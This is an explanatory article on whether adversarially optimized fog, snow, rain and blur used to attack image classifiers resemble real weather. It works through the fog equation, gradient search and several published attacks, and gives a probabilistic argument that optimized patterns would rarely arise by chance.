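# Physical plausibility of adversarially optimized weather perturbations

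## How weather becomes a set of images to search, and what "plausible" can mean

Adversarially optimized weather is simulated fog, snow, rain or blur whose settings a computer search has tuned to make a particular image model fail. Researchers add it to ordinary photographs to learn how badly a model might do outdoors, which matters most for machines that act on what a camera sees, such as self-driving cars. They usually compare it with random weather, which comes from the same simulator but with settings drawn by chance. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, 2019) found that random versions of its image distortions lowered accuracy moderately, while optimized versions caused large drops.

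Those drops indicate a risk on real roads only if a camera there could capture something like the tuned images. Researchers often frame this as whether the images are "plausible", a word that covers several different questions.

### Classifiers and adversarial examples

An image classifier is a program that takes an image, stored as a grid of pixel brightness values, and returns a score for every class on a fixed list, such as "bus" or "lakeside". The scores add up to one, and the class with the highest score is the classifier's answer. The scores depend on the classifier's parameters, a very large number of internal values that training adjusts to reduce a quantity called the loss. A common choice is the cross-entropy loss, minus the natural logarithm of the score for the true class. If the true class gets a score of 0.9, the loss is about 0.1, and if it gets 0.01, the loss is about 4.6.

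An attack reverses this procedure. The attacker holds the parameters fixed and changes the image to increase the loss, according to lecture notes from MIT CSAIL, a computer science laboratory. If the change produces a wrong answer, the altered image is an adversarial example.

The definition must also limit the allowed changes, because anyone can defeat a classifier by painting the whole image black. Kaufmann and colleagues therefore assign each image a perturbation set, which contains every altered version the attacker may choose. An adversarial example is a member of that set that the model misclassifies, although it classified the original correctly. The same model can look robust under one perturbation set and highly vulnerable under another.

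In most of the older work the set consists of tiny pixel changes. Each pixel may move by, say, 4 steps on a brightness scale of 255, in any direction and independently of its neighbours. People can hardly see the difference, and nothing about it resembles weather. To get weather, the researcher puts a simulator between the attacker and the pixels:

x′ = A(x, δ), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here x is the clean image, A is the simulator, and x′ is its output. The symbol δ stands for the settings the attacker controls, which may be a single fog density or the brightness of every snowflake. The bars denote the size of δ, measured either by its largest single entry or by its ordinary length (the square root of the sum of squares). The budget ε limits how far the search may move the settings. The perturbation set contains every image the simulator can produce within this budget. The formula covers the fog, snow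 and blur attacks in ImageNet-UA, the benchmark described by Kaufmann and colleagues.

The number of settings matters as much as the budget. With one setting, the perturbation set is a line of images running from less weather to more. If each of several thousand flakes or patches has its own setting, the same small ε gives the attacker an enormous variety of patterns to choose from.

### How the search works

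A researcher could search one or two settings by trying a fine grid of values, but a grid over thousands of settings has too many combinations to try. The standard tool for that case is projected gradient search.

1. Choose starting settings δ, at random or at some default.
2. Produce the weather image x′ = A(x, δ), run the model on it, and compute the loss for the true class.
3. Work backwards through the model and the simulator to find the gradient. For each setting, this is the rate at which the loss would rise if that setting rose slightly.
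4. Move the settings a small step in the direction that raises the loss.
5. If the step has left the budget, move δ back to the nearest point inside it. This is the projection.
6. Repeat from step 2 for a fixed number of rounds.

Step 3 requires access to the model's internals and a simulator whose output changes smoothly with its settings. Many weather generators do not meet the second condition without modification. Kaufmann and colleagues had to rebuild existing snow and fog effects before they could search them this way.

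Cevher (2024), in *Mathematics of Data*, gives the form that practitioners prefer, δ ← π(δ + α · sign(∇f(δ))), where ∇f is the gradient of the loss, α is the step size and π is the projection. Because the update uses only the gradient's sign, every setting moves up or down by the same amount in each round, however weakly it affects the loss. Cevher notes that the literature wrongly calls this procedure "descent", even though it searches for a higher loss. Some papers do use descent. In an earlier version of *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) choose a wrong class beforehand and lower the loss for that class, which pushes the model towards predicting it.

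The search proceeds by local steps and is not guaranteed to find the worst image in the set. If it fails, a better search might still succeed.

### The fog equation

Fog is the easiest weather to follow through this process, because a short, old piece of physics describes it. *Haze Visibility Enhancement* (Li, You and colleagues, 2016) gives the full derivation. Fog consists of water droplets, which the paper puts at 1 to 10 micrometres in radius and 10 to 100 per cubic centimetre. The droplets scatter away part of the light travelling from an object to the camera, and they also scatter daylight from elsewhere into the camera's line of sight. Meteorologists call this added light airlight.

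For the lost light, cut the air between object and camera into thin slabs of thickness ds. Each slab removes the same small share, β ds, of whatever light enters it. The number β is the scattering coefficient, the share of light that fog removes per unit of distance, and a higher β means denser fog. Losing a constant share per metre gives exponential decay, so after a distance d the fraction of the light that remains is

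t = exp(−βd)

This fraction t is the transmission.

Now the added light. A slab at distance s from the camera scatters an amount of daylight A β ds towards it, where A stands for the brightness of the fog (and has nothing to do with the simulator A above). The fog nearer the camera then dims that contribution by exp(−βs). One might expect a further loss because light spreads out with distance, but the camera's cone of view takes in more droplets at exactly the rate at which the light from each one weakens, and the two effects cancel. Adding the slabs from s = 0 to s = d gives A(1 − exp(−βd)), or A(1 − t). The two parts together are what the camera records:

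H = I t + A(1 − t)

H is the brightness of a pixel in the foggy image and I is its brightness in clear air. The equation is a weighted average of the pixel's own colour and the colour of the fog, with more weight on the fog the farther away the object is. For a very distant object, t is practically zero and only A remains, which is why A is also the brightness of the foggy horizon.

This equation makes several assumptions. The usual version describes uniform fog, with one density and one brightness for the whole scene. It uses the same β for red, green and blue light, which is reasonable for droplets larger than the wavelength. *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data* (2017), which introduced the Foggy Cityscapes driving images, notes that a constant A is generally valid only by day. A fuller treatment, as in *AutoWeather4D* (2026), separates absorption from scattering and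 adds up the light from each source according to its angle, so a street lamp in fog can have a glow. The usual equation also takes I from a photograph of a clear day, including any sharp shadows from the sun.

An experiment supports the mixing part of the model for daytime fog. Narasimhan and Nayar (2000), in *Chromatic Framework for Vision in Bad Weather*, photographed two scenes, one in three different fogs and the other in three hazes. If each pixel is a mixture of its own colour and the fog's colour, then its colours under the three conditions must lie on one plane in colour space. The average departure from such a plane was 0.25 degrees for fog and 0.31 degrees for haze. This is a close fit, but the test did not check whether the mixture changes with distance as the exponential requires.

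A simulator also needs the distance d for every pixel, and errors in d visibly distort the image. In *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, Mohamed and Huang (2026) show that a method for filling in gaps in laser distance measurements placed the sky 40 to 50 metres from the camera in one case. At a visibility of 150 metres, the equation would then let through roughly 40% of the clear sky's light, when the fog should hide the sky entirely.

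### A worked example

Weather services report fog as visibility, which has to be converted to β. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) measures visibility as the meteorological optical range, V. WMO's *Measurement of Visibility* defines this as the length of path that reduces a beam of light to 5% of its original strength. Setting exp(−βV) = 0.05 gives V = ln(20)/β, or about 3/β.

If visibility is 50 metres, β is 3/50, or 0.06 per metre. The fraction of light that gets through the fog is exp(−1.2), or 30%, from an object 20 metres away and exp(−6), or 0.25%, from one 100 metres away.

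For example, a dark car (brightness 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1) might be beside a white van (0.8) in fog with a brightness of 0.85, close to the average that Mohamed and Huang measured in one collection of real foggy daytime photographs. At 20 metres, the car appears at 0.65 and the van at 0.84. The gap between them has shrunk from 0.6 to 0.18 but is still easy to see. At 100 metres, both round to 0.85. The remaining gap of 0.0015 is less than half of one step on the 255-step scale of an ordinary image file, so the file would usually store the car and the van as the same grey.

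Fog like this does occur. The official limit for fog is a visibility of 1,000 metres, which corresponds to a β of 0.003 per metre, and the Met Office's *How fog affects travel*, from the British weather service, applies the label "dense fog" below 50 metres, where severe disruption on the roads begins. (The Met Office's *Mist, fog, and haze* draws the line for dense fog at 100 metres.)

The factor of 3 is a convention. *UniSER* (2025), a system for removing haze and similar effects from images, uses 3.912, which follows from a limit of 2% rather than 5%. With that factor, a visibility of 50 metres means a β of 0.078, and the object at 20 metres keeps 21% of its light, compared with 30% under the WMO definition. Two simulators set to "50 metres" can therefore produce noticeably different fog.

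### Searching over fog

In *AdvHaze*, Gao, Guo and colleagues (2021) applied gradient search to this equation. The search adjusts the brightness A and the density β, each with its own budget. It starts from A = 0.9 and β = 0.1 and takes ten steps of 0.01, so neither value can move more than 0.1 from its start. They keep A equal across the three colour channels, since coloured haze usually looks strange. In one example, where the fog can vary smoothly across the image, a classifier mistakes a lakeside for an alp.

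In the equation, a slight rise in β changes a pixel at the rate d · t · (A − I). Pixels that already have the colour of the fog do not change. Very near objects barely change because d is small, and very distant ones because t is small. The effect is largest at a distance of 1/β, which is a third of the visibility, or about 17 metres in the example above. With uniform fog, the search adds up these changes across all pixels, weighted by how much each pixel affects the model's output, to get a single number that determines whether it thickens or thins the fog.

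A budget in β is also an awkward measure of weather. A rise of 0.01 per metre cuts visibility from 50 metres to 43, a change few drivers would notice. The same rise cuts visibility from 1,000 metres, the official threshold for fog, to about 230. Gao and colleagues take their distances from MiDaS, a network that estimates relative depth, so their β can't be converted directly into visibility in metres.

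### Four meanings of "plausible"

If an image stays within the budget, the simulator can make it. If we also call the image plausible, we may mean that it is physically possible, that it is probable, that it looks real, or that people can still recognize what it shows. A probable image is always physically possible, but otherwise an image can meet one of these criteria and fail another.

An image is physically possible if some arrangement of air, water, light and camera could produce it, however rarely that arrangement occurs. Fog with 50 metres of visibility on a beach at noon in July is possible, because droplets can reach that density there, but it is improbable. The Met Office describes fog as far less likely to affect travel in summer.

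An image is probable if real weather is likely enough to produce something like it where and when the model is in use. Judging this requires weather records, and the answer changes with the place, season and hour. In a valley that often has fog, a camera would regularly record a November morning with visibility down to 200 metres and a lorry 400 metres up the road. But the lorry is at twice the visibility distance, so only 0.25% of its light gets through the fog, and nobody could tell from the photograph whether anything is on the road.

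Perceived realism is whether people take simulated weather for real weather, and researchers measure it by asking them. Mohamed and Huang collected 440 judgements on pairs of images, and people preferred the new simulator's fog to an older method's in 93% of them. This comparison only ranks the two simulators, so the preferred fog could still look artificial beside a photograph. Viewers also don't check the physics. If a search altered the fog's density in a real photograph from each pixel to the next, by amounts too small to see, people would still accept the fog as real, even though no bank of droplets in moving air could hold a pattern that fine.

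An altered image is recognizable if people can still name what it shows. Kang and colleagues make this part of their definition of an attack, which must not change the true label as a human would judge it, and Kaufmann and colleagues ran a human study to check that their distortions met this condition. An image can easily meet it without looking like real weather, since a bus behind turquoise fog is still recognizable as a bus. Mohamed and Huang criticize earlier simulators, including Foggy Cityscapes, for giving fog an unnatural colour cast, when real fog is close to neutral grey.

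Meteorologists faced the problem of recognition long before computer vision researchers did. The WMO defines daytime visibility as the greatest distance at which a black object of suitable size "can be seen and recognized" against the horizon, and the Met Office's *How we measure visibility* also requires that an observer be able to identify the object, not just see it. The contrast needed for this depends on the observer. The WMO uses an agreed value of 5%, but reports that other authors have proposed thresholds from 0.77% to 20%. In the fog of the worked example, where β is 0.06 per metre, visibility is 27 metres with the 20% threshold and 81 metres with the 0.77% threshold.

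## The view that optimized weather is a realistic worst case

The argument for optimized weather is that it can find realistic failures that other tests miss. Attacks on individual pixels alter an image in a way that nothing outdoors does. Random weather is more realistic, but tests that use it measure average accuracy, which can be high even if a model fails in one snowfall in a thousand. A search through simulated weather is meant to find that snowfall in the laboratory.

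Kaufmann and colleagues argue that the worst inputs a deployed model receives will be varied and are unlikely to stay within a few brightness steps of a clean photograph. In the 2019 version of the paper, Kang and colleagues write that their fog attack "simulates worst-case weather conditions", and add that coping with bad weather is a safety-critical priority for autonomous vehicles. The 2023 revision keeps the phrase about worst-case weather but omits the remark about vehicles. In *Adversarial Rain Attack and Defensive Deraining for DNN Perception* (2020), Zhai, Juefei-Xu and colleagues argue that nobody can photograph or simulate every kind of rain, least of all the hard cases that mislead a model, so the model itself should guide the simulator towards those cases.

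### How the fog, snow and blur attacks work

The fog attack uses the diamond-square algorithm, a method from 1980s computer graphics for drawing clouds and other irregular surfaces. The algorithm fills a square grid with numbers that set the brightness of the fog.

1. Give each corner of the grid a value.
2. Set the centre of the square to the average of its corners, plus an offset.
3. Set the midpoint of each side to the average of its nearest neighbours, plus another offset.
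4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 on the smaller squares, with smaller offsets each time, until every grid point has a value.

Ordinary fog rendering draws the offsets at random. The large early offsets produce broad banks of fog, and the small late ones add wisps. In their attack, Kang and colleagues choose the offsets by gradient search instead. If the grid has a point for every pixel, a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has about 50,000 offsets to adjust. The calculation ignores distance, so the thickest fog can lie over a tree rather than the hill far behind it. In uniform fog, the hill would always lose more of its light than the tree.

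The snow attack changed between the two versions. In 2019, Kang and colleagues scattered small patches at random places in the image and optimized their intensity and direction. Their flakes could fall at different angles, whereas an earlier random snow effect had given all flakes the same angle. They used an exponential distribution for the intensities so that the gradient could pass through the simulator, which produced many faint flakes and a few bright ones. In 2023, Kaufmann and colleagues started from a grid that consisted almost entirely of zeros and used a filter to spread each non-zero point into a flake. The positions of these points were random, and the attacker could change only their values, which set the brightness of each flake.

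Blur appears only in the revision. The simulator makes a blurred copy of the photograph with a Gaussian filter, which replaces each pixel by a weighted average of its surroundings, and then mixes the two versions pixel by pixel:

x′ᵢ = (1 − mᵢ) xᵢ + mᵢ bᵢ

Here xᵢ is pixel i of the sharp image, bᵢ is the same pixel of the blurred copy, and mᵢ is the share of blur. The search controls the shares, and a second Gaussian filter smooths them so that neighbouring pixels get similar amounts. Kaufmann and colleagues describe the result as an approximation of motion blur, but it is closer to the blur from an out-of-focus lens. A Gaussian filter spreads a scene equally in all directions, while motion blur smears it along the direction of movement.

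The revision gives these settings for ImageNet, a large general collection of labelled photographs:

| Attack | Free settings | What the budget limits | Low / medium / high budget | Rounds of search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | Inputs of the diamond-square algorithm | The largest single setting | 0.3 / 0.5 / 0.7 | 80 |
| Snow | Brightness of each flake | All settings together (square root of the summed squares) | 10 / 15 / 25 | 100 |
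| Blur | Share of blur at each pixel | The largest single setting | 0.1 / 0.3 / 0.6 | 40 |

With a fog budget of 0.5, the search can move every offset by 0.5 at the same time. With a snow budget of 15, it can change more flakes only by changing each one less, such as 225 flakes by 1 each or 900 by 0.5 each. None of these figures corresponds to a visibility in metres or a rate of snowfall.

In 2019 Kang and colleagues defined the budget differently. They kept the range of the settings fixed and used ε for the size of the distortion, which for fog ran from 128 to 8,192. They raised ε until a model trained on the attack fell below 25% accuracy or the images confused people. For fog, the trained model still had 64.7% accuracy at the largest size, so they must have stopped there because the images confused people.

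The two versions also include different attacks in their headline scores. The 2019 score averages six, including fog and snow. The 2023 score averages eight, including snow, but fog and blur have moved to a list of eleven extra attacks that don't count toward it.

### What the drops in accuracy establish

The searches find images that the models misclassify. ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, recognized 94.2% of clean photographs in a test with 100 classes. Kang and colleagues' published scores imply that its accuracy averaged about 12% under optimized fog and 8% under optimized snow across the six budgets. In a test of 1,000 photographs for the revision, Kaufmann and colleagues found that a ResNet-50 scored 75.2% on clean images, 74.8% under random snow and 3.1% under snow optimized against it.

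Calling such images worst-case weather also requires evidence that real weather could look like them, and there is little. The diamond-square algorithm is useful in graphics because its random draws usually look natural. A search that chooses all the offsets together can find a pattern that random draws would almost never produce, even if each offset is within the normal range. Neither version of the paper compares the attacked images with photographs of real fog or snow.

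The comparison with random snow also has a weakness, because that snow lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by less than half a percentage point, and a real snowstorm would surely lower it more. The worst snow is not necessarily the heaviest, since optimization can make the flakes fainter. The test photographs show things like chow dogs and espresso makers, so the link to driving is an analogy.

### Rain from a watering can

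Zhai and colleagues tried to reproduce optimized rain with real water. Their simulator starts from a black image with bright dots at random positions, each standing for a drop. In the main experiments, the dots make up at most 0.5% of the pixels. To imitate how drops move while a camera shutter is open, the simulator shifts the dots in small steps along one direction and adds up the shifted copies to form streaks. It then adds this rain layer to the photograph. They leave out the light that drops reflect and bend from their surroundings.

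The search adjusts the dots, which determine the intensity of the rain, and the shift, which determines the direction and length of the streaks. It also adjusts a separate set of weights for each drop, which make that drop's streak brighter or smoother. Each of these has an upper limit. The search runs for 20 rounds and keeps the image with the highest loss.

On 1,000 photographs, the optimized rain misled Inception v3, the classifier used in the search, 98.6% of the time. Normal rain with the same streak area misled it 45.5% of the time. With much sparser rain, at 0.1% of the pixels, the rates were 81.5% for optimized rain and 39.3% for normal rain. The comparison is slightly inexact because the normal rain comes from a different renderer and the two kinds are matched in streak area but not in brightness.

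Zhai and colleagues also tested the denser rain on three classifiers not used in the search. The optimized version misled them 50.1% to 62.5% of the time, while the normal version, simulated without any search, still misled them 41.6% to 44.0% of the time. The advantage of optimization shrank from 53 percentage points to between 8 and 19, so most of the extra harm was specific to the model used in the search.

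Zhai and colleagues also tested Faster R-CNN, a program that finds and labels objects in a scene, on KITTI, a collection of driving photographs. Optimized rain lowered the program's detection score from 74.6 to 5.6 out of 100. They give no score for normal rain on these photographs, so it is unknown how much of the drop comes from optimization.

In the water experiment, Zhai and colleagues took a clean picture of some objects and ran the attack on it to get the harmful settings. They then poured water from a watering can, using the amount of water to represent the rain's intensity and an electric fan to set its direction. They left out the brightness and texture of individual streaks because they could not control them. Faster R-CNN failed on both the simulated rain and the real water. They do not state how many scenes they tried or how often they repeated the test, and they report no trial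 with water poured at ordinary settings.

They anticipate the objection that nobody controls natural rain, and reply that they do not claim to control it. The experiment is meant to show that a simulator guided by the model can reproduce the natural rain that makes the model fail.

This reply answers one part of the objection, because a worst-case test doesn't need an attacker. Engineers design bridges for gusts that nobody aims at the bridge, and a shower that blinds a detector is dangerous whether or not anyone arranged it. But the reply depends on the disputed assumption that the optimized image matches some shower that falls naturally. The water experiment could support this only if the harmful settings from the simulator were still harmful when reproduced with the can, and most of them were not. In the simulator, the search shapes the streak of every drop. With a can and a fan, the experimenters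 could control only roughly how much water fell and at what angle.

Even optimizing those two settings, the amount and the angle, may have made no difference. Testing this would require using the same can and fan with random amounts and angles to see whether the detector failed less often. It might have failed just as often, given how often normal simulated rain misled the classifiers. Water from a can also falls more slowly than rain. A drop that has fallen one metre travels at about 4.4 metres per second, while a raindrop 2 millimetres across falls at about 6.5, so water from the can leaves shorter streaks at the same exposure.

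The experiment is evidence that real falling water can make an object detector fail. It is still unclear whether the search helped to find the water that would do this.

### The claim in 2025 and 2026

Recent papers still present optimized weather as realistic, though they differ greatly in how much the search controls. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Semantic Decoupling-Based Two-Stage Rainy-Day Attack for Revealing Weather Robustness Deficiencies*, attack models that connect images with text. They adjust the rain's intensity, density, streak length, streak width, direction and blur. They also add pools of light with adjustable position, strength and size, because rain often comes with uneven lighting. The simulator has no usable gradient, so they search with CMA-ES, a method that tries a batch of settings and draws the next batch closer to the ones that did the most harm.

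Researchers tested 300 photographs on four versions of CLIP, a model that scores how well a description fits an image. Accuracy fell from 97% to 35% on one version, and from 93% or more to between 42% and 58% on the other three. The same images also reduced the accuracy of models that answer questions about pictures. LLaVA-1.5, for example, fell from 68% to 38%. All the models date from 2021 to 2024.

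Using few settings supports the view that optimized weather is realistic, because real weather is far more likely to come close to six numbers by chance than to 50,000. Other parts of the design support it less. The first stage of the attack may give the rain layer up to 70% of the weight in the mixed image, although a penalty discourages large changes. The lights also account for part of the effect, since accuracy on the first CLIP version fell by 36 percentage points without them and 62 with them. Hu and colleagues compared their rain with other attacks but not with random settings of the same rain, and they did not test real rain.

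Zhuang, Xie and colleagues (2026) give the search far more freedom in *Physically-Induced Atmospheric Adversarial Perturbations*. Their attack, FogFool, adds fog to satellite photographs. They call it physically plausible because the fog starts as Perlin noise, another graphics method for cloud-like patterns. The search then adjusts the fog in every colour channel of every pixel, about 150,000 values for a 224 by 224 pixel image. A narrow Gaussian filter smooths the result after each round. Zhuang and colleagues set no explicit budget and rely on the fog's structure to keep the attack plausible.

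Their settings nevertheless imply a limit on the perturbation. Each of the 20 rounds moves a fog value by at most 1/255, so the search can shift it by at most 20/255 in total. The blending formula multiplies this by 0.6 × 0.8, or 0.48, so the search changes each pixel of the final image by at most about 10 steps on the 255-step brightness scale.

Most classifiers kept more than 90% of their clean accuracy in unoptimized fog of this density, but the optimized attack succeeded on 96.8% of the images in one dataset and on nearly all of them in a second. The fog that a person would notice is almost harmless, and the damage comes from a faint pattern within it that is not much stronger than an ordinary pixel attack. Zhuang and colleagues use the unoptimized version to represent "natural atmospheric interference".

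One result counts in favour of this view. Images optimized against three classifiers also misled five others, each at least 74% of the time on the larger dataset, and did so more often than the pixel attacks in the same comparison. The pattern must exploit something these models share, but that doesn't show that real fog could form it.

*Snowball Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Classification* (2025) describes patches of snow at chosen spots on a road sign, where they look like the result of ordinary winter weather. The evaluation is digital, but anyone could put snow on a sign by hand, so this is a realistic form of sabotage, and the objection that attackers can't control the weather doesn't apply. How often falling snow would cover the same spots is a separate question.

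Other work on driving treats attacks and weather separately. *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing the Safety and Robustness of Autonomous Driving* (2025) classes attacks as deliberate, malicious scenarios and snow, rain, fog and sunlight as natural changes, which it considers more likely in real-world testing. *Lost in Fog* (2026) tests a driving model that combines vision and language under two fixed fog densities, meant to represent visibilities of about 500 and 100 metres, with the fog applied to all cameras at once.

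Fixed settings can also misrepresent the weather. *Lost in Fog* uses scattering coefficients of 0.3 and 0.7 for two settings whose stated visibilities differ by a factor of five. Under the WMO definition, cutting visibility to a fifth requires five times the scattering coefficient, but 0.7 is only about 2.3 times 0.3. If both settings use the same distance scale, at least one of the stated visibilities is wrong.

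## The view that optimized weather is adversarial noise in the form of weather

The objection to calling these images realistic is that optimized weather is adversarial noise passed through a weather simulator. Temperature, moisture and wind determine where real fog thickens and where snowflakes fall, and none of them depends on the parameters of an image classifier. A gradient search uses those parameters to set every patch of fog. Real fog could form the same pattern only by coincidence, which becomes less likely with each patch that has to match.

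FogFool, the fog attack on satellite photographs, is a clear case. Zhuang and colleagues also ran it with a wrong class chosen in advance, and the classifiers assigned that class to 97.7% of the images in one dataset and 99.9% in the other. The search changes the fog so little that it looks nearly the same whichever class the experimenter picks. Whether the classifier labels a harbour as a golf course or a runway depends on the experimenter's choice, which has no counterpart in the atmosphere.

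JPEG compression can also remove much of the effect. On the ResNet50 classifier, the untargeted attack succeeded on 96.6% of images, but on only 30.1% after compression at medium quality. Fog that hides a building would still hide it after compression. Smoothing the image, a second clean-up method, removed less of the pattern, and the attack on another classifier still had a success rate of 68.3%, so the harm isn't all in the finest detail.

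### Writing noise as fog

With enough free settings, a weather simulator can reproduce almost any adversarial noise. The fog equation shows how. Suppose that every pixel of a black-and-white photograph may have its own scattering coefficient β. A slight rise in β changes a pixel at the rate given earlier, d · t · (A − I), so to change it by any small amount c, the attacker solves for the density:

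Δβ = c / (d · t · (A − I))

The dark car from the earlier example is 20 metres away in fog with a visibility of 50 metres, and its value of d · t · (A − I) is about 3.9. A typical pixel attack changes brightness by 4 steps out of 255, or 0.016, which requires a Δβ of 0.004 per metre. The attacker can therefore reproduce the pixel attack on the car with fog whose visibility varies between about 47 and 54 metres from one pixel to the next. This method fails only for pixels that barely respond to β. Uniform fog can't reproduce the attack this way because β is the same at every pixel, so comparing uniform with varying fog directly tests the objection.

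Optimized weather does, however, affect models differently from ordinary pixel noise. In *Distracting Downpour*, Schmalfuss, Mehl and Bruhn (2023) attacked programs that estimate how each point in a scene moves between two video frames. A strong pixel attack shifted the estimates of FlowFormer, an accurate recent program, by 14.7 pixels on average, and those of the older FlowNet2 by 11.8. Optimized snow shifted FlowFormer's estimates less than FlowNet2's, by 7.1 pixels compared with 16.8. Kang and colleagues likewise found that training a classifier against pixel noise substantially improved its scores on all their other attacks except fog. These results don't refute the objection, which is about how the search arranges the pattern rather than what the pattern is made of.

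### A model small enough to count

A toy model shows how unlikely the coincidence is. It divides the weather into n cells, each slightly thicker or slightly thinner than average. Each cell raises or lowers the classifier's score for the true class by one unit. In some cells the thicker setting lowers the score, and in others the thinner setting does. The cells act independently, and the model is linear, so their effects add up.

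A search sets every cell to its harmful value, and the score falls by n. Random weather amounts to tossing a coin for each cell. These shifts mostly cancel, so the average total shift is zero and the typical total shift (the standard deviation) is the square root of n.

To bound the chance that random weather does at least half the worst harm, let S be the total shift in the harmful direction and λ any positive number.

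1. For one cell, the average of exp(λ × shift) over the two outcomes is (exp(λ) + exp(−λ))/2, which is never more than exp(λ²/2).
2. The cells are independent, so the average of exp(λS) is at most exp(nλ²/2).
3. If S is at least n/2, then exp(λS) is at least exp(λn/2). This can happen with a probability of at most exp(nλ²/2 − λn/2), or the average would be too high.
4. The bound is lowest at λ = 1/2, where it equals exp(−n/8).

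| Cells (n) | Worst shift | Typical random shift | Chance of at least half the worst harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.4 | exactly 1/4 |
| 64 | 64 | 8 | at most about 3 in 10,000 |
| 1,024 | 1,024 | 32 | at most about 3 in 10⁵⁶ |

Two cells can both be harmful, both be helpful, or be one of each in either order. These four cases are equally likely, and only two harmful cells reach half the worst harm, so the exact probability is 25%. The formula gives an upper bound of 78%, which is correct but too loose to be useful. The bound is still loose for 64 cells, where the exact probability is about 4 in 100,000. For 1,024 cells, the probability is so small that its precise value hardly matters. A billion cameras taking 30 pictures a second since the Big Bang would have taken about 10²⁸ pictures, and that many random patterns would still be very unlikely to include one that reached half the worst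 harm.

The harmful pattern need not look unusual. If the cells that should be thicker are scattered among those that should be thinner, the worst pattern is as irregular as any other. The snow attack in *Distracting Downpour* can adjust the position, brightness and transparency of each of 3,000 particles, about 24,000 numbers. Schmalfuss and colleagues report that people can't tell the result from random weather, even though optimization more than doubled the error of some programs, and they take this as a sign of realism. But a pattern can look random and still be very unlikely to occur by chance, just as any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards is.

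### Smoothness and the number of free choices

Real fog is smooth, so neighbouring cells can't vary independently. If the 1,024 cells form a 32 by 32 grid and each 4 by 4 block must vary as a unit, there are 64 independent choices, and the bound rises from 3 in 10⁵⁶ to 3 in 10,000. With 16 by 16 blocks there are only four choices, and a direct count gives 5 chances in 16.

These figures assume that thickening any cell in a block pushes the score in the same direction. If the harmful directions within a block are mixed, the effects of its cells largely cancel. With random directions, the worst pattern made of 4 by 4 blocks shifts the score only about a fifth as far as the worst pattern of single cells. In that case, smoothness makes the worst available pattern easier to hit by chance but also less harmful.

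FogFool smooths its fog too little to benefit much from this. Its filter has a width of 0.7 pixels, so one pass averages over roughly six pixels. The changes from the first round go through the filter 20 times, which spreads them over about 120 pixels. A 224 by 224 image in three colours therefore still has roughly 1,200 to 25,000 independent patches. By contrast, the rain attack by Hu and colleagues uses only six numbers for the rain and four for each added light. If six settings behaved like six cells, random rain would do at least half the worst possible harm about one time in nine, and the argument from coincidence would be weak.

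### Where real networks differ from the toy

The square root in the toy model also appears in work on real classifiers. In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved that if the boundaries between classes are nearly flat, random noise must be about √d times as strong as the worst-case noise to change the classifier's answer, where d is the number of values in the image. If an attacker may search only m randomly chosen directions, the factor is √(d/m). They tested the second formula on four networks, and the noise required was within 10% of the prediction on average, even when m was a hundredth of d.

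This result also implies that restricting the search gives limited protection. An attacker confined to a hundredth of the directions needs noise only ten times as strong as the unrestricted minimum, which can still be hard to see. In one demonstration, Fawzi and colleagues allowed only combinations of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" at various places and sizes, and found an invisible overlay that made a network output "pineapple". A simulator that can produce only snowflakes may restrict the attacker just as little.

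Real networks break several of the toy's assumptions:

- Cells don't count equally. A flake over a road sign matters more than one over the sky. With unequal weights w, the bound still holds if n is replaced by (Σ|w|)² / Σw². If one of the 1,024 cells counts 100 times as much as each of the others, this effective n drops to about 114 and the bound rises to 6 in 10 million. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise* (2018) makes a similar condition explicit, since it derives the √d rule for linear classifiers with randomly chosen weights.
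- Weather has an average effect. The toy's random patterns cancel out, but fog reduces contrast everywhere and flakes always cover something. The model describes only departures from average fog.
- Some textures are harmful without any alignment. *On Procedural Adversarial Noise Attack And Defense* (2021) reports that patterns from standard graphics formulas can mislead networks across different images and models. *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks* (2018) had proposed Perlin noise, the starting point for FogFool, for this purpose, because an attacker can generate it without access to the model.
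- Smooth directions are not random directions. *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* (2018) found harmful patterns to be much denser among smooth patterns than among patterns in general, until the smoothing left too few directions. *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* (2019) attributes the advantage to smoothness itself and not to the smaller search, but found it significant only for models that someone had trained or modified to resist attacks.

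The result also depends on setting the threshold at "half the worst harm", and a classifier may fail well below it. With 1,024 cells, a shift of 100 is about a tenth of the worst case, and random weather reaches it about once in 1,000 draws. If a shift that size changes the classifier's answer, natural weather will cause failures fairly often, even though the pattern found by the search will never occur. The toy model therefore shows that the optimized image is improbable, but finding out how often the classifier fails requires testing it on random weather.

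### Fainter snow that does more harm

The 2019 snow attack is a visible example of alignment. Below a set of sample images, Kang and colleagues note that the snowflakes "decrease in intensity after optimization" but expose the classifier's weaknesses better than heavy random snow. They report no measurements of the flakes' brightness, so this observation is based only on the samples.

This view fits the toy model well, because the harm there depends much more on how the flakes are arranged than on the amount of snow. If 1,024 flakes each have a tenth of their usual effect but all push in the harmful direction, they shift the score by 102, while the same number of random flakes at full strength typically shifts it by 32.

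The flakes may also have dimmed partly because the attack targeted a particular wrong class. Heavy snow hides the dog in the photograph, but it also hides any faint pattern that would suggest the wrong class. An attack that only had to make the classifier miss the dog might have kept the flakes brighter.

The observation can support either side. Light snow is more common than heavy snow, so a classifier that fails in light snow would be a serious concern. But the search made this light snow harmful by selecting which flakes to brighten, whereas the brightness of real flakes isn't selected to cause errors. Researchers could help decide between these readings by shuffling the optimized brightness values among the flakes. If the shuffled snow were harmless, the original effect would come only from how those values were arranged.

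### When an attack is worth defending against

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) make the general case against studying attacks that nobody would carry out. They treat a threat model as the rules of a game, which set the attacker's goal, knowledge and permitted moves. They argue that anyone who studies a set of rules for the sake of security should give at least one convincing example of a real situation in which those rules apply.

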